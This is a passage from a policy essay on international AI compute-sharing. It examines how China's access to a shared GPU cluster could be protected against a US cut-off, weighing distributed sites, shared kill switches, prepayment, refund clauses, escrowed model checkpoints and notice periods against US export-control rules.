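An AI project would find it hard to copy this. The accelerators are the most important part of its cluster and come from one American company, and the other partners could replace China's money or its Ascend chips fairly quickly. China would have similar leverage only if it did a distinct share of the work that the project would struggle to replace, such as producing training data or testing models. In the split-hardware design, Chinese engineers would at least learn from doing that work in China, and nobody could switch off their machines.

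ITER's record is also weaker evidence than it seems. The reactor has not started operating, and its managers plan to begin research in 2034, so no member has yet had access that another might want to cut off. A fusion experiment gives nobody a military advantage in the near term. If it did, the American and Chinese governments would probably have treated each other's engineers very differently.

### What could guarantee access?

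Negotiators could reduce these risks in several ways, although none of them would bind a US government that was determined to end the access.

The project could spread the computers over several countries. This would protect China if one host changed its mind, but not against the US government, which controls the chips in all of them and can add countries to its list. It would also reduce the computing power available for a single job, because the November rule counts linked sites together. Suppose the project divides the Beijing institute's 1,000 H100s equally between Switzerland, Malaysia and the UAE. Each site would give the institute about 333 chips, or 5.3 million TPP, so if the sites were separate, none would need a licence under § 744.24. But the researcher's 500-chip job would no longer fit in any of them. If the project linked the sites to run that job, they would count as one data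 centre with 15.8 million TPP. Yet a member that lost access to one site would want the sites linked, so that its jobs could move to the others.

If China held one of MacAskill's shared kill switches, it could retaliate for losing access but could not use the switch to keep that access. If Washington had the institute's accounts closed and China responded by stopping the whole cluster, the other nine members would lose 9,000 chips because of a decision that eight of them may have had no part in. They would be unlikely to agree to that in advance. A narrower version might be acceptable, in which the operator could suspend a member only with the approval of two governments from opposite sides or of an agreed panel. That would protect members from an overcautious operator or host. However, an American company would still have to obey a legal order from Washington, which gives China a strong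 reason to insist on an operator from another country.

Prepayment is sometimes a good way to reserve scarce computing power, but here it would put China's money at risk. China's $43 million share of the example cluster comes to about $900,000 a month over four years. If China paid everything at the start and lost access after a year, $32 million would be in dispute. If it paid at the end of each month, it would owe money when access ended and have no prepayment to recover. Iran's loan to Eurodif is an example of the risk of paying first.

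China could go further and ask for its computing time early. A tenth of the cluster, or 1,000 chips, for four years is the same amount of computing as 4,000 chips for one year, so if access ended after that year, China would already have received its full entitlement. But 4,000 H100s come to 63 million TPP, more than five times the threshold, and Washington would be less willing to license them than 1,000 chips for four years. The other members might also worry that China would leave after the first year. They could solve this by having China pay for computing as it uses it, so that neither side is owed money or computing for long.

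Refund clauses would limit the financial loss from a cut-off. Commercial contracts usually excuse a company that fails to deliver because its government ordered it to stop, so a refund clause in the operator's contract might be worth little. A treaty could instead make the member government that caused the cut-off responsible, and let an international tribunal decide disputes. But tribunals take years and have trouble collecting from states that refuse to pay. It would be better for each government to deposit the money in a neutral bank beforehand, so that the tribunal only has to release it.

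However, a refund would pay for the chip-hours but wouldn't make up for the lost time. If Washington ended access just before a training run finished, China would have to start again on its own chips, which might take much longer. And no plausible refund would deter a US government that thought its lead in AI was in danger. Even the $4 billion for a tenth of a million-chip cluster is small compared with what American companies spend on data centres in a month.

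Giving China a copy of the work would compensate it better. Training programs regularly save the current state of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume after a failure. The members could deposit an encrypted copy of each Chinese checkpoint with a neutral third party, such as a Swiss institution, which would release it to China if anyone ended the access without the panel's approval. China would then lose at most a few days of training. BIS no longer has a separate control on model weights, so US law might not prevent this. But the US government would be promising to hand over the model just when it had decided that China shouldn't have it. It might accept this for a model that predicts harvests, but almost certainly not for a frontier model.

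As a more modest guarantee, the treaty could require six months' notice before any member lost access. That is much shorter than the notice CERN gave Russia, but long enough to finish most training runs. The United States would demand an exception for emergencies and would decide what counts as one, so the clause would mainly protect against changes that nobody regards as urgent, such as a new host government or an expiring licence. A US licence could also be written to last as long as the project's planned work.

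China's own computers are a better safeguard than any of these clauses. On ChinaTalk's figures, losing the institute's 1,000 H100s would reduce China's total computing power by less than 0.02%, and losing a tenth of a million-chip project would reduce it by less than 2%. China could accept either arrangement even if it expected to lose access in a few years. The equal split of inference that Goldstein and Salib propose would be riskier, because two-thirds of China's AI use would then depend on machines abroad, and no refund clause or neutral host would make that safe for China.
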